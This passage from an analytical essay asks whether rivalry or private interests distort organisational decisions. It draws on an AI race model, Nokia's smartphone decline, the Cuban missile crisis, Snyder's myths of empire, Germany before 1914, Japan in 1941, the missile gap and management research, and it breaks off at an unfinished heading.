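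One test is whether the choice was poor by the organisation's own goals. In the table, releasing early without a rival gives up 10, which a loyal leadership would have no reason to do. When there is a rival, the comparison must hold the rival's behaviour fixed. Both teams in the race model end up with half of what they could have had, yet each has made its best choice given what the other is doing. The comparison must also use the estimates people had at the time, because a good decision can turn out badly. The test may not help if the stated goal is too vague to rule anything out.

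The best evidence comes from cases where personal stakes change but rivalry doesn't. If the lock company tied the product chief's bonus to the first year's returns instead of the launch date, and she then asked for ten more weeks, the old bonus was very likely part of the reason for the earlier date. But other things usually change at the same time. A board often changes bonuses because it has already become more cautious, and a new executive brings new beliefs as well as a new contract. An unchanged decision can also mislead. When a rival is about to launch, removing the private gain of 15 doesn't change the decision (40 against 30), although the same gain would decide it in a year with less competition.

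### How the two causes combine

Rivals create personal stakes. A board that fears a competitor may offer bonuses for beating it, and an executive whose company comes second may lose standing or a job. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as a feature of the team, but it could as easily belong to the leader. Suppose losing the race would mean a loss of 0.5 for each of two organisations. With µ = 1, both would take every precaution. But if both leaders want to be remembered for getting there first, feel the loss as 1 and decide on that basis, safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises to 50 per cent.

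Rivalry can also make a small private interest decisive. Suppose the organisation in the table doesn't know whether the rival will launch. A loyal leadership should release now only if it puts the chance of a launch above 50 per cent. A decision-maker with a private gain of 5 would wait if no rival were near (30 for releasing against 35 for waiting), but would release now if the chance of a rival launch were above 25 per cent.

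Anyone who wants an early release therefore has a reason to exaggerate the threat from the rival. If the true chance is 30 per cent, releasing now is worth 29.5 and waiting is worth 33.5. If a faction persuades the board that the chance is 60 per cent, those figures become 34 and 32, and a board loyal to the organisation votes for the release. The organisation ends up 4 worse off than if it had waited, although the minutes show a serious discussion of competition.

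*Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the view that a government should try to reach AGI, or artificial general intelligence, before anyone else. On that view, some other actor is racing or soon will be, so the government should avoid rules or voluntary limits that slow its own work. Inflated estimates of a rival can strengthen the case for racing, as the supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union did in the United States in the late 1950s. But the claim about a rival may also be true, and the person making it sincere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and in February 2026 Anthropic made its commitment to pause depend partly on its lead over competitors. To tell a sincere warning from a convenient one, a board needs an estimate of the rival from someone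 who doesn't gain from the answer.

### Nokia and the smartphone

Nokia sold about half the world's smartphones in 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone. By 2010 its share had fallen to 34 per cent, while Apple's had risen from 3 to 16. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) uses 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts to explain why. It concludes that top and middle managers had feared different things.

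Nokia's top managers feared competitors and shareholders. They had learned about the iPhone roughly a year before its launch, and the chief executive raised touch screens at every executive meeting. One manager was alarmed to hear that the phone would run on Apple's computer operating system. They also feared for their jobs, since an executive who missed quarterly targets would soon lose the job. They knew that Symbian, Nokia's own operating system, needed replacing, but did not say so publicly because they feared hurting sales and morale.

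Nokia's middle managers were mostly afraid of people inside the company. Interviewees said the chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, shouted at staff in front of their colleagues, and another executive pounded a table so hard that fruit flew off it. Managers worried about losing status, resources or their jobs, and Finland had few comparable employers. They had little fear of Apple, and many thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, the faster mobile connection of the time. Nokia's leaders also publicly played down the threat.

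Top managers passed the pressure on as deadlines without explaining how serious the threat was, and middle managers promised to meet deadlines they thought impossible. One software manager said that when he gave realistic estimates, somebody else always promised more, and his responsibilities were cut. Units that expected to be late kept quiet, hoping another unit would have to admit a delay first. One manager recalled a supervisor telling staff to move the points on a chart to make progress look better. "Top management was directly lied to," he said. The top managers had little software expertise and could not check what they were told. Products came out a year or two late, but in meetings they were always said to be one or two months from completion, so nobody started improvements that would have taken six months.

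Nokia kept focusing on new handsets, with 40 to 50 product programmes a year, while its software fell behind. It meant the N97, released in 2009, to beat the iPhone, but a top manager called the phone a "total fiasco". Nokia replaced its chief executive in 2010 and turned to Microsoft for software in 2011.

Rivals and private interests both contributed. Competition frightened the top managers, their demands made honesty riskier for the people below them, and middle managers withheld bad news to protect their positions. If this was capture, it began below the people who made the decisions. Vuori and Huy stress that the middle managers acted mostly out of fear, not calculation. One knew that hiding problems would hurt him more later, and compared it to putting off the dentist, but he was still protecting a private interest.

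Comparing people with different stakes supports the internal explanation. One software leader had earned millions of euros and so depended less on Nokia. He confronted top managers directly and ended up sidelined. But he had also worked there for more than 15 years, so he may have spoken up because he knew more.

Evidence from other companies is mixed. Motorola's share of all mobile phones fell from 14 to 2 per cent between 2007 and 2010, and Sony Ericsson's fell from 9 to 3, so established phone makers lost market share even without Nokia's managers. But Samsung adopted Google's Android software and grew. Apple's middle managers were also frightened under Steve Jobs, but he understood the technology well enough that they could not easily mislead him. Fear may therefore do the most damage where leaders can't check what they are told.

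The interviews took place between November 2012 and February 2014, when everyone knew that Nokia had lost. In hindsight, people may remember ordinary doubts as clear warnings, and managers who gave false reports have a reason to remember their bosses as frightening. Vuori and Huy tried to guard against this by separately asking people at different levels about the same events and by pressing for concrete episodes. They also read nearly 1,000 articles and books, along with internal documents. Some of the evidence predates the outcome, including two employees' notes from 2005 to 2007 that mention fear.

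Vuori and Huy then showed their account to 23 interviewees, of whom 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 former managers, and 34 of the 37 who replied confirmed the main findings. The views of the other 294 are unknown. People who share the same hindsight also can't correct it for one another. Vuori and Huy chose Nokia because it was an extreme case, and they don't claim that fear was the only cause of its decline. The study provides strong evidence that middle managers withheld bad news, but weaker evidence that Nokia would have kept its lead if they hadn't.

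Other groups inside the company could also steady its leaders. *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (Vuori and Huy, 2022) describes how various groups helped Nokia's top managers contain their first emotional reactions to the options as the company moved from phones to network equipment between 2007 and 2013.

### Why the diagnosis matters

Agreements among rivals address external pressure. If both companies in a race agree to wait and each can check that the other is doing so, a loyal leadership will wait. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that AI companies work together on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent when three companies race and 4.1 per cent when they follow a common rule. If one company slows down alone, the risk falls much less,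 because its rivals slow only part of the way. In September 2026, five AI developers and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Gan expects to have little effect on speed. It commits them to safety controls and audits but lets each company go as fast as it likes.

A board can address private gain by changing a bonus, requiring an independent test report or taking the decision away from someone with a stake in it. These internal measures would not make a loyal leadership wait when a rival was about to launch. An agreement with rivals would not stop the decision-maker who privately gains 15 by releasing early.

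When both causes are present, as in the top right of the table, removing only one does not change the decision. The decider still releases without the rival (40 against 35), and the rival still makes release the better choice without the private gain (40 against 30). The organisation waits only if both are removed. A board that reforms its bonuses and sees no change in behaviour may therefore wrongly conclude that the bonuses were never a problem.

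## What does the history of states show?

The history of states is a good place to look for decisions in which a department or a coalition got its way at the country's expense, because government records often become public after lost wars, through inquiries or when archives open. Companies can keep their minutes private permanently. Historians can sometimes compare what a minister told his colleagues with what he wrote in his diary the same day, although the people who wrote these documents often cared how the story would look.

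### Bargaining inside a government

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) explains the blockade in three ways. In the first, the government acts like a single person choosing the best response. The second is based on the routines of large organisations, such as an air force that already has a plan for bombing Cuba. The third, which made his 1971 book *Essence of Decision* famous, is bureaucratic politics, in which policy results from bargaining among officials.

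The bargainers are officials, such as the president, department heads and their staff. Each job gives its holder certain powers and a partial view of the problem. Established procedures determine who takes part in a decision and who carries it out. Since nobody has enough power to impose a whole plan, the result may be a mixture that no participant would have chosen. The process also rewards overconfidence. An official who thinks the arguments divide 51 to 49 has to argue as if he were sure, or others who are sure will overpower him.

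These officials need not be selfish. In Allison's account, most of them fight for what they believe is right, but their jobs influence what they believe. The head of a department reads its reports, needs the loyalty of its staff and loses standing when it loses money. The saying "where you stand depends on where you sit" describes this influence. In a 1949 dispute over the B-36 bomber, the Navy wanted the money for an aircraft carrier, and Admiral Radford called the plane a bad gamble with national security. The Secretary of the Air Force, Stuart Symington, said it could destroy targets that armies might need years to reach.

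*Bureaucratic Politics* (1972) developed the approach into a general framework for foreign policy. Allison and Halperin did not claim to have a tested theory or think that analysts had to choose between it and treating the state as one actor.

Allison's best example of departmental rivalry is the delay in finding the missiles. On 4 October a committee of intelligence officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, but the successful flight did not take place until 14 October. In between, the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilots should fly it. If the plane had flown three weeks earlier, Kennedy would have had more time to consider alternatives before the missiles became usable.

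Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, reviewed the same dates and attributed only five of the ten days to the rivalry. An engine failure and bad weather caused the rest. The committee had also kept planes away from western Cuba since 10 September, partly because losing one would have embarrassed Kennedy, who was defending a policy of patience. The president's priorities therefore contributed more to the delay than his subordinates' rivalry did.

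Krasner's larger objection is that a president has more power than the officials he bargains with. He appoints the heads of departments, decides who gets to speak to him and can dismiss people who oppose him. Two of Kennedy's most important advisers in the crisis, his brother Robert and his aide Theodore Sorensen, had no department to defend on the issue. Officials also didn't always take the position that their department's interests would suggest. The uniformed military wanted to use force, but Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, at first took a much more peaceful line. Kennedy ruled out relying on diplomacy alone. In Krasner's view another president could have chosen differently, so blaming the bureaucracy for the choice gives leaders an excuse.

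Krasner conceded that departments can set policy when a president pays no attention, and he found Allison more convincing on how officials carry out orders than on how leaders make decisions. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy ordered the Navy to draw the blockade closer to Cuba to give the Soviet leader more time. Allison inferred from the ships' positions that the Navy had not done so, though he admitted the record was unclear. In the 1991 Gulf War, likewise, the president controlled the agenda and the main choices, while the armed services had most influence over tactics, weapons and post-war budgets.

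In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) pointed out that people who want the same thing can argue bitterly about how to get it, and that Allison never properly separated conflicting goals from conflicting beliefs. If Kennedy's advisers all wanted the missiles out of Cuba without a nuclear war, their argument over bombing or blockade was an honest disagreement about how to achieve that, and no faction had captured the decision.

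Bendor and Hammond also asked why a president would bargain with people he can dismiss. He might have to if they have allies in Congress or know things he doesn't. But subordinates who know more than he does would do better to steer him quietly, since open bargaining would alert him that something was wrong. The blockade also appears to have been what Kennedy wanted, whereas under the model we would expect a compromise that nobody intended. The model includes so many influences, down to each official's personality, that it is hard to think of an outcome it could not explain. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein thought that the book's revised edition, published in 1999, still left some of the conceptual problems unresolved.

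A narrower claim about official positions survives these objections. Schub argues that leaders who are short of time rely on advisers to collect information, and that each adviser specialises in his department's work. Some report on an adversary's politics, which are hard to assess, and others on its military forces, which are easier to assess. A leader can therefore hear confident reports from military advisers and doubtful ones from political advisers, even if all of them are loyal.

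### Why great powers overreach

Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) covers decades of policy rather than single crises. Several industrial powers expanded until their rivals united against them or their empires cost more than they brought in, and some kept expanding after the damage was clear. A state that wanted only security should have stopped earlier.

Snyder tested three theories of why they did not. According to realism, states expand because the world is dangerous and conquest can make them safer, so they should stop when it no longer does. According to the misperception theory, leaders misread the world, often because they learned the wrong lesson from an earlier war. If so, people who lose from expansion should hold the mistaken beliefs about as often as those who profit. Snyder favoured the theory of domestic coalitions, which predicts that the people who profit will hold these beliefs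 most firmly, and that the beliefs will do most damage where a few concentrated interests share power.

| Country and period | Who held power | Overexpansion expected |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, early twentieth century | Army, navy, heavy industry, landowners | Severe |
| Japan, between the world wars | Army, navy, allied industrial groups | Severe |
| Britain, Victorian era | Parliament and a widening electorate | Limited |
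| Soviet Union, after 1945 | A party leadership able to discipline factions | Limited |
| United States, Cold War | Elected government with many interest groups | Limited |

The process starts with groups that gain a great deal from one kind of expansion while the whole country bears the burden, such as a navy that wants ships or a steelmaker that wants contracts. None of them can win over the government alone, so they logroll, each supporting the others' plans in return for support for its own. Each group may want to confront only one foreign power, but the combined programme provokes several at once.

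The public has to pay for the coalition's policies and might refuse, so the coalition presents them as necessary for national survival. Snyder called the recurring justifications myths of empire. They include the beliefs that conquest pays for itself, that losing one outpost will lead to losing all the rest, that whoever attacks first has the advantage, and that threats make opponents back down. Generals and colonial officials can spread these ideas easily because few outsiders know enough to contradict them.

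Leaders may begin by using the myths without believing them. In what Snyder called blowback, the public and younger officials who grew up hearing the myths believe them years later, and a leader who wants to retreat can't explain why without losing his supporters.

Snyder expected less overexpansion in democracies, where the people who bear the burden can vote the coalition out and open debate exposes bad arguments. He also expected less under a single ruler or a close-knit leadership, which bears more of the total burden and can order a faction to stop. But that protection depends on the ruler's judgement, since nobody can stop a ruler who believes the myths. Democracies can logroll too. Snyder traced part of America's Cold War expansion to a bargain between politicians who cared most about Europe and others who cared most about Asia.

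In 2007 the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli published a formal account of leaders who gain from wars that harm their countries. In a simplified version, a country has an even chance of winning a war. Victory would bring it 100, and fighting costs it 80, win or lose. On average, the country loses 30 (50 − 80). But a ruler who would take a fifth of the winnings and bear a tenth of the costs can expect to gain 2 (10 − 8). His share of the gains is twice his share of the costs, and any ratio above 1.6 (80 ÷ 50) would make him prefer war.

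Jackson and Morelli found that two leaders who are not biased towards war can always agree on a payment that both prefer to fighting, provided they can trust each other to keep the agreement. A sufficiently biased leader may refuse every possible payment. But a country can benefit from choosing a somewhat biased leader, because rivals will offer more to avoid a fight. A leader's taste for war therefore does not prove that he is serving himself at the country's expense.

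Kelly (2012), in *China & Snyder's "Myths of Empire" (1)*, admires Snyder's case studies but thinks the theory has almost too many steps. It runs from late industrialisation through cartels and propaganda to encirclement and war, and if one step didn't lead to the next, this could go unnoticed if the war happened anyway. Kelly also notes that the theory can't explain empires before industrialisation, and that only one of Snyder's five countries is non-Western.

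### Germany before 1914

The coalition theory fits Germany most easily. In a passage reproduced in *Quote of the day* (2013), Snyder traces German expansionism to the country's late and sudden industrialisation. Banks financed large-scale heavy industry, which organised itself into cartels. The owners had sunk their money into plant they couldn't easily put to other uses, so their political interests were also fixed.

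In June 1897 Alfred von Tirpitz, the incoming head of the Imperial Navy Office, named Britain as Germany's most dangerous naval enemy in a memorandum. The navy law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships, and a second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38. Tirpitz set up a press office to win public support, and the steel and arms maker Krupp helped finance a Navy League that claimed about a million members by 1914. Grimmer-Solem's *Imperialist Socialism of the Chair* describes a well-organised and influential campaign for the fleet by university professors, including the economist Gustav Schmoller.

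The great landowners of eastern Germany wanted protection from cheap Russian grain and had little interest in battleships. In 1902 the parliament raised the grain tariff. In 1930 the historian Eckart Kehr described a trade in which industry got its fleet and the landowners got their tariff. Snyder built on this account. The fleet antagonised Britain, the tariff antagonised Russia, and the army's plan to attack France through Belgium gave Britain another reason to fight.

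There is less evidence for an explicit bargain than the story suggests. Four years passed between the first navy law and the tariff. The navy laws also needed the votes of the Catholic Centre Party, which belonged to neither side of the supposed bargain. In 1974 the historian Geoff Eley argued that the fleet was not central to the government's efforts to unite industry and the landowners. Many Germans, especially Kaiser Wilhelm II, simply liked the idea of a great navy.

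Even so, the fleet looks like a poor choice by Germany's own standards. Tirpitz had promised that it would make Britain careful or friendly, but Britain built more ships and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. German leaders partly corrected the mistake by giving the army priority from 1912, and in 1913 Tirpitz accepted a smaller fleet than Britain's. The fleet's supporters probably did not control policy completely, since they lost funding to the army two years before the war.

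For years Germany's war ministry had resisted enlarging the army, partly because a larger army would have needed more middle-class officers, whom aristocratic officers distrusted. When the general staff asked for about 300,000 more men in 1912, the ministry cut the request by more than half. In this case, a private interest held back the army's expansion.

The decision for war is much harder to attribute to the coalition. On 5 and 6 July 1914 the Kaiser and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, after consulting a handful of soldiers and officials. Tirpitz was on holiday, and industrialists and landowners had no part in the decision. The nationalist leader Heinrich Class later wrote in his memoir that the industrialist Hugo Stinnes had told him in 1911 that Germany would dominate Europe's economy if it had a few more years of peace.

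Historians have argued most about a meeting on 8 December 1912. The Kaiser's naval adviser, Admiral Müller, noted in his diary that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, called war unavoidable and wanted it soon. Tirpitz asked to delay it by eighteen months. Fritz Fischer, whose work in the 1960s blamed Germany's leaders for the war, treated the meeting as evidence that they had planned it. But Müller wrote that the result was practically nothing, and the government did not prepare the economy for war afterwards.

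Other historians place more weight on Germany's position. France and Russia had been allies since 1894, four years before the first navy law, so the fleet can't have caused that alliance. Russia planned to enlarge its army by about 40 per cent by 1917 and was building railways towards the German border. Germany's foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, recalled Moltke telling him in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight before Russia was ready, although Jagow wrote his account after Germany had lost. A united leadership with no departmental interests could have reasoned the same way.

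German politics had contributed to the outside threat. Tariffs on Russian grain in the 1880s and an official ban in 1887 on lending against Russian bonds had helped push Russia towards France. The evidence for internal capture is best for the fleet and tariffs. It is weakest for July 1914, since by then leaders loyal to the national interest would also have been frightened, partly because of what earlier coalitions had done.

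### Japan and the decision of 1941

In Japan the armed services had a formal way to bring down a government. From May 1936 only serving generals and admirals could become army and navy ministers. In July 1940 the army minister resigned, the army refused to name a successor, and the cabinet fell.

Japan's army wanted to expand on the Asian mainland and prepare for war with the Soviet Union, while its navy wanted to move south towards the oil of the Dutch East Indies and prepare for war with the United States. Japan could not afford both, but on 7 August 1936 the government adopted the Fundamentals of National Policy, which endorsed both plans and promised forces for each. This is a clearer case of logrolling than the German one, because a single document contained both sides of the bargain.

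The war in China, which began in 1937, made the shortage of resources worse. In July 1941 Japan's leaders agreed to move further south while preparing to attack the Soviet Union if an opportunity arose. Japanese troops then occupied southern Indochina. The United States froze Japan's assets and in August stopped selling it oil. Japan had been getting about four-fifths of its oil from America. On 6 September its leaders decided to complete preparations for war by late October while diplomats continued to negotiate.

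Several naval leaders doubted that Japan could win. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had said that he could promise victories for six months to a year but had no confidence in a war of two or three years. On 12 October the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, met his main ministers to decide whether to continue negotiating. The navy minister, Koshiro Oikawa, left the choice to Konoe and did not say that the navy was unready. Before the meeting, Akira Muto, a senior army official, had reportedly told Konoe's secretary that the army could restrain its officers if the navy openly said it did not want war.

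The navy had reasons to keep quiet. For years it had justified its budgets by preparing to fight the United States. If it admitted that it could not, its steel and fuel might have gone to the army. At a conference on 1 November, officials spent hours arguing over steel. The army's chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, recorded in his notes that he asked the new navy minister whether he would agree to war if the navy got its steel, and that the minister nodded.

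This is unusually direct evidence of a bargain, but Sugiyama was a party to it, and his notes may make the navy look worse than it was. Officials burned many records in August 1945. At the war crimes trials and in memoirs, former naval officers blamed the army, which left the navy with a better reputation than it had perhaps earned. Oikawa may also have sincerely believed that the choice between war and peace belonged to the prime minister.

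Historians who emphasise outside constraint start with Japan's shortage of oil. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told his colleagues in October that the fleet was burning 400 tons an hour. Japan had reserves for about two years, or less if it fought. The United States wanted Japan to leave China and so give up a war that had killed more than 100,000 Japanese soldiers. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 1988 that Japan's leaders knew the odds and reasonably preferred a risky war to a slow defeat without fighting.

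Even without rivalry between the army and navy, Japan's leaders might have fought in December 1941 if they valued their position in China as highly as he supposes. But the embargo was a response to Japan's move into Indochina, which followed years in which neither service would give up its programme. A search for internal capture should therefore start in 1936, when Japan still had oil and time. It is harder to know what a single loyal planner would have done then, because many civilians supported expansion in China and Japan's leaders had seen other powers raise tariffs against its exports.

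### The missile gap

The two wars leave it unclear how far each department's interest distorted its advice. American estimates of Soviet missiles around 1960 allow something closer to a measurement, because several agencies answered the same question in the same document and photographs later showed who was right.

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass production. In August 1960 the US intelligence agencies estimated how many of these missiles it would have ready.

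| Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 450 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 270 | 400 |
| Navy and Army | 50 | 125 | 200 |

The agencies' figures matched their budget interests. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers of its own, gave the highest figures. The Navy and Army, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The CIA had no missiles to buy, and its figures fell in between.

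That same month, the first successful American spy satellite returned film covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 better coverage had ruled out most of the suspected sites. The agencies then jointly estimated that there were 10 to 25 launchers, although the Air Force dissented and still thought there were about 50. Later research found only a handful, including four at Plesetsk in northern Russia.

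If the true figure for mid-1961 was about five, the CIA's estimate was too high by 145 and the Air Force's by 195. The Air Force's presumed interest can explain at most the extra 50, because the CIA, which had no missile programme, shared the rest of the error. Even the Navy's estimate was ten times the true figure. Analysts in every agency had to guess what a secretive country might be building in places no aircraft had photographed, and they tended to estimate what it could build instead of what it had built.

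If the Navy had given the highest estimate, someone could have explained that by its budget too. The Navy was buying submarines that carried nuclear missiles, and a large Soviet force able to destroy American missiles on land would have been an excellent argument for buying more.

The inflated estimates had less influence on President Eisenhower than on the public. He had seen the U-2 photographs and refused to build as many missiles as the highest estimates seemed to require. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and increased missile production in 1961, although McNamara told reporters in February 1961 he saw no gap. The number of missiles built depended heavily on what each president wanted, as Krasner would expect.

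Departmental interests may also help explain why the missiles were missing. Allison suggested that the Soviet Union built few of them partly because its Ground Forces controlled missiles until 1960 and cared mainly about war in Europe. American analysts who pictured the Soviet government as a single planner had no reason to expect that. But the first Soviet intercontinental missile was also huge and slow to fuel, so even a united leadership would have had reason enough to wait for the next one.

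A single dispute can match departmental interests by chance. Rhodes (1994), in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, tested whether such interests explained decades of decisions about which ships and aircraft the US Navy should have. Aviators, submariners and surface officers form rival communities within the Navy, and all three have produced chiefs of the service. If officials favour their own branch and have the power to do so, a chief who had been an aviator should have shifted money towards carriers and aircraft, and a submariner towards submarines. Rhodes found that the chief's background did not explain the decisions, and that shared ideas about how the Navy would fight explained them better.

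His result is stronger evidence against the aphorism about where officials sit than a few counterexamples from the missile crisis, because he chose a setting where departmental interest should have been easy to find. It doesn't rule out every form of internal politics. If the three communities had agreed to protect each other's shares, their funding would also have stayed much the same whoever was chief. Comparing chiefs would not reveal such a bargain, which could be wasteful for the country.

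### What famous cases can establish

Documents can show how a decision came about. The Fundamentals of National Policy prove that Japan endorsed two programmes it could not afford together, and the 1960 estimates prove that the agencies' disagreements matched their interests. It is harder to establish that a disinterested leadership would have chosen differently, because historians rarely find a moment when personal stakes changed and the foreign threat did not.

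They also tend to study disasters. Suppose that 80 of 100 governments rely on logrolling, the trading of political favours, and 10 end in a ruinous war, but logrolling has no effect on which ones do. About 8 of the 10 failed governments will still have relied on it. A historian who reads only those ten archives will find favours traded before most of the disasters and may conclude that the trading caused them. The historian would have to look at the other 90 governments to learn that about 72 of them also traded favours and avoided a ruinous war.

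Snyder partly avoided this by including Britain and the United States, which usually pulled back from their worst commitments, and by comparing periods within each country. But he knew how each case had ended, and with five countries and a theory with many parts, he could usually find some difference between them that fitted the theory.

The historical record is uneven. In the 1920s the German foreign ministry published forty volumes of pre-war documents, selected to counter the charge that Germany had caused the First World War. Historians know far more about the Japanese conferences that led to Pearl Harbor than about meetings at which someone talked the armed services out of a bad plan. In 1912 Germany shifted money from battleships to the army, which was a defeat for one of the most powerful lobbies in Europe, but this decision gets much less attention than the laws that funded the fleet.

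## Do internal politics make companies decide worse?

Researchers who study companies can avoid some of the historians' problems. They can choose firms without knowing which will fail, question executives who are still in office, and compare decisions that went well with decisions that went badly. Management researchers have mostly used interviews and questionnaires, while financial economists have looked at which divisions of a company receive money to invest and what they earn with it.

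### Eight microcomputer companies

Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988), in *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments*, studied eight privately held makers of small computers near San Francisco in 1984 and 1985. They interviewed all 52 members of the companies' top management teams, meaning the chief executives and their direct reports. A typical interview lasted 90 minutes.

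At each company the chief executive named two or three major decisions, and the researchers picked one to reconstruct, such as whether to build a computer compatible with IBM's. They asked each executive factual questions, such as when the issue first came up. Executives also rated, from 0 to 10, how much influence each colleague had and how often they allied with that colleague to push a proposal through. The researchers counted only covert moves as political behaviour, not open argument, however heated.

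| Company | Chief executive's power | Lead over the next executive | Alliance score | After-tax return on sales, 1984 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.6 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 4% | Little change |
| Alpha | 9.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | −1% | Sales fell slightly, profit rose |
| Cowboy | 9.1 | 3.1 | 5.2 | −49% | Closed |
| Neutron | 9.1 | 2.3 | 4.9 | −31% | Bankrupt |
| Omicron | 8.4 | 1.2 | 3.8 | −9% | Sales rose 50%, made a profit |
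| Promise | 8.9 | 1.3 | 3.2 | −1,280% | Sales rose 500%, losses shrank |
| Forefront | 8.3 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 9% | Sold shares to the public |
| Zap | 7.5 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 8% | Sales rose 50%, sold shares to the public |

The first four companies had the most powerful chief executives and the most political behaviour. The chairman of First wanted to change the company's name. His vice-presidents thought he had dropped the idea, but he kept considering it privately and raised it again only three weeks before he decided. Several of them held regular "outlaw staff meetings" outside the chain of command. The head of marketing hired consultants to present his objections, because he expected the chairman to dismiss him as a "foot-dragger" if he raised them himself. None of them seemed to enjoy this, but they thought it was the only way to influence a chairman who didn't listen.

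Disagreement alone did not lead to politics. Zap had the most conflict of the eight companies but very little political behaviour. Its executives argued over whether to raise money by selling shares to the public or by forming an alliance with another firm. The head of manufacturing would have made a great deal of money from a public sale, and he argued for it openly. The president chose the alliance, and the head of manufacturing told the researchers he was satisfied just to have raised the issue.

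Executives in the political companies also went back to the same one or two allies whatever the issue, unlike in models of logrolling, where partners change whenever somebody offers a better trade. The allies were usually of a similar age, had joined at the same time, or worked in the next office. First's heads of sales and marketing worked in a building about a mile from everyone else and called themselves "the bad guys". Zap, Forefront and Promise also had executives with adjoining offices or a shared past, but these executives did not form lasting coalitions.

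These habits weakened the opposition. First's heads of finance and marketing were the most active opponents of the new name, but they belonged to different pairs and neither asked for the other's help. At Alpha, the president decided to build an IBM-compatible computer against the wishes of his whole team. The head of research thought the head of sales supported the decision, but the head of sales strongly opposed it. Models of vote trading generally assume that people know what their colleagues want, but these executives often didn't.

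The four political companies performed worse than the other four. If politics and performance were unrelated, that split would occur by chance only one time in 70. But Eisenhardt and Bourgeois developed their theory by repeatedly comparing these same eight companies, so they had many chances to find a pattern that fitted. The split is also less clear in the 1984 results, when First made a profit while Omicron and Promise lost money. Alpha and Forefront have nearly the same alliance scores (4.5 and 4.4), so classifying one as political and the other as open depends on what their executives said in interviews.

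Politics could have harmed these companies by taking up time and blocking information. First's head of marketing was busy lobbying while the distributors of a major new product fought a price war. But poor performance can also cause politics. Neutron was already weak when it hired a president to take charge, and he then concentrated power in his own hands. At Omicron, an easygoing chief executive replaced a domineering one, politics declined, and sales rose the following year. That order of events suggests politics had been harming the company, although a new chief executive changes many other things too. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois accepted that politics and poor performance could each cause the other.

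### Larger samples

Dean and Sharfman (1996), in *Does decision process matter?*, followed 52 decisions in 24 companies over time and found that the more political decisions were less successful. They allowed for how favourable the business environment was and how well each company carried out its decision, since a sensible choice can fail because the market collapses or the staff bungle it. Each company supplied about two decisions on average, and decisions by the same executives in the same market are not independent evidence, so the sample is effectively smaller than 52.

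Elbanna and Child (2007), in *Influences on strategic decision effectiveness*, asked whether the pattern also held in Egypt. They studied political behaviour, intuition and the careful use of information, along with seven features of the decision, the environment and the organisation that might change the effects of these three. They too found that political decisions tended to be less effective, which makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to American business.

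The most informative of these surveys is British. Shepherd, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2020), in *Political Behavior Does Not (always) Undermine Strategic Decision-Making*, approached 5,968 companies with 50 to 500 employees. Only 236 had made a suitable recent decision and could offer two executives who knew it well. Of these, 117 returned both questionnaires. Nearly half the decisions concerned marketing, such as support for a new product. The rest were reorganisations, new business investments such as acquisitions, and purchases of premises or equipment.

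One executive at each company answered six questions about politics during the decision, including whether colleagues had hidden or distorted information and whether they had put their own interests first. A second executive rated the quality of the decision, so one person's bad mood could not produce both a high politics score and a low quality score. The researchers also allowed for the company's profits over the previous five years, its size, how hostile its market was and how thoroughly the executives had gathered information.

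Political behaviour had a standardised coefficient of −0.26, so when politics was one standard deviation above average (about one point on the seven-point scale), the quality rating was 0.26 standard deviations lower, or about a third of a point. Without adjustment the correlation was −0.30, so differences in politics accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in quality. The effect is modest, and many political decisions in the sample were rated higher than many open ones.

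Lou, Shepherd and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Politics*, found an effect of almost the same size when they studied only acquisitions. They used a database of deals to identify 996 acquisitions that British companies made between 2015 and 2018, and obtained answers about 109 of them. They measured success by combining the buyer's return on assets over the following three years with an executive's opinion of the acquisition. The coefficient for political behaviour was −0.28.

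An executive may want an acquisition in order to run a larger company or collect a bonus for completing the deal, and a group that favours a target can hide an unflattering report on its finances from colleagues. *Playing Politics* measured political behaviour in general, so its results don't show which of these things happened. Its sample also excluded deals that never went through, so it would have missed cases where politics helped, such as one group of executives lobbying in private to stop a ruinous acquisition.

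None of these surveys identified the factions. In 2005 the management researchers Jiatao Li and Donald Hambrick studied teams whose factions were known from the start. They surveyed managers of about 70 joint ventures between Chinese and foreign companies, where each parent company had sent its own people. When the two sides differed more in age, length of service, sex and ethnicity, managers reported more conflict and worked together less, and the ventures performed worse.

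In this study, poor results are less likely to have caused the divisions, because the parent companies chose the managers and poor results can't change a manager's age. But a parent might still send an unusual group of managers to a venture that was already in trouble. It is also unclear how much of the conflict came from the managers having little in common and how much from their parent companies wanting different things from the venture.

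### When politics does less harm

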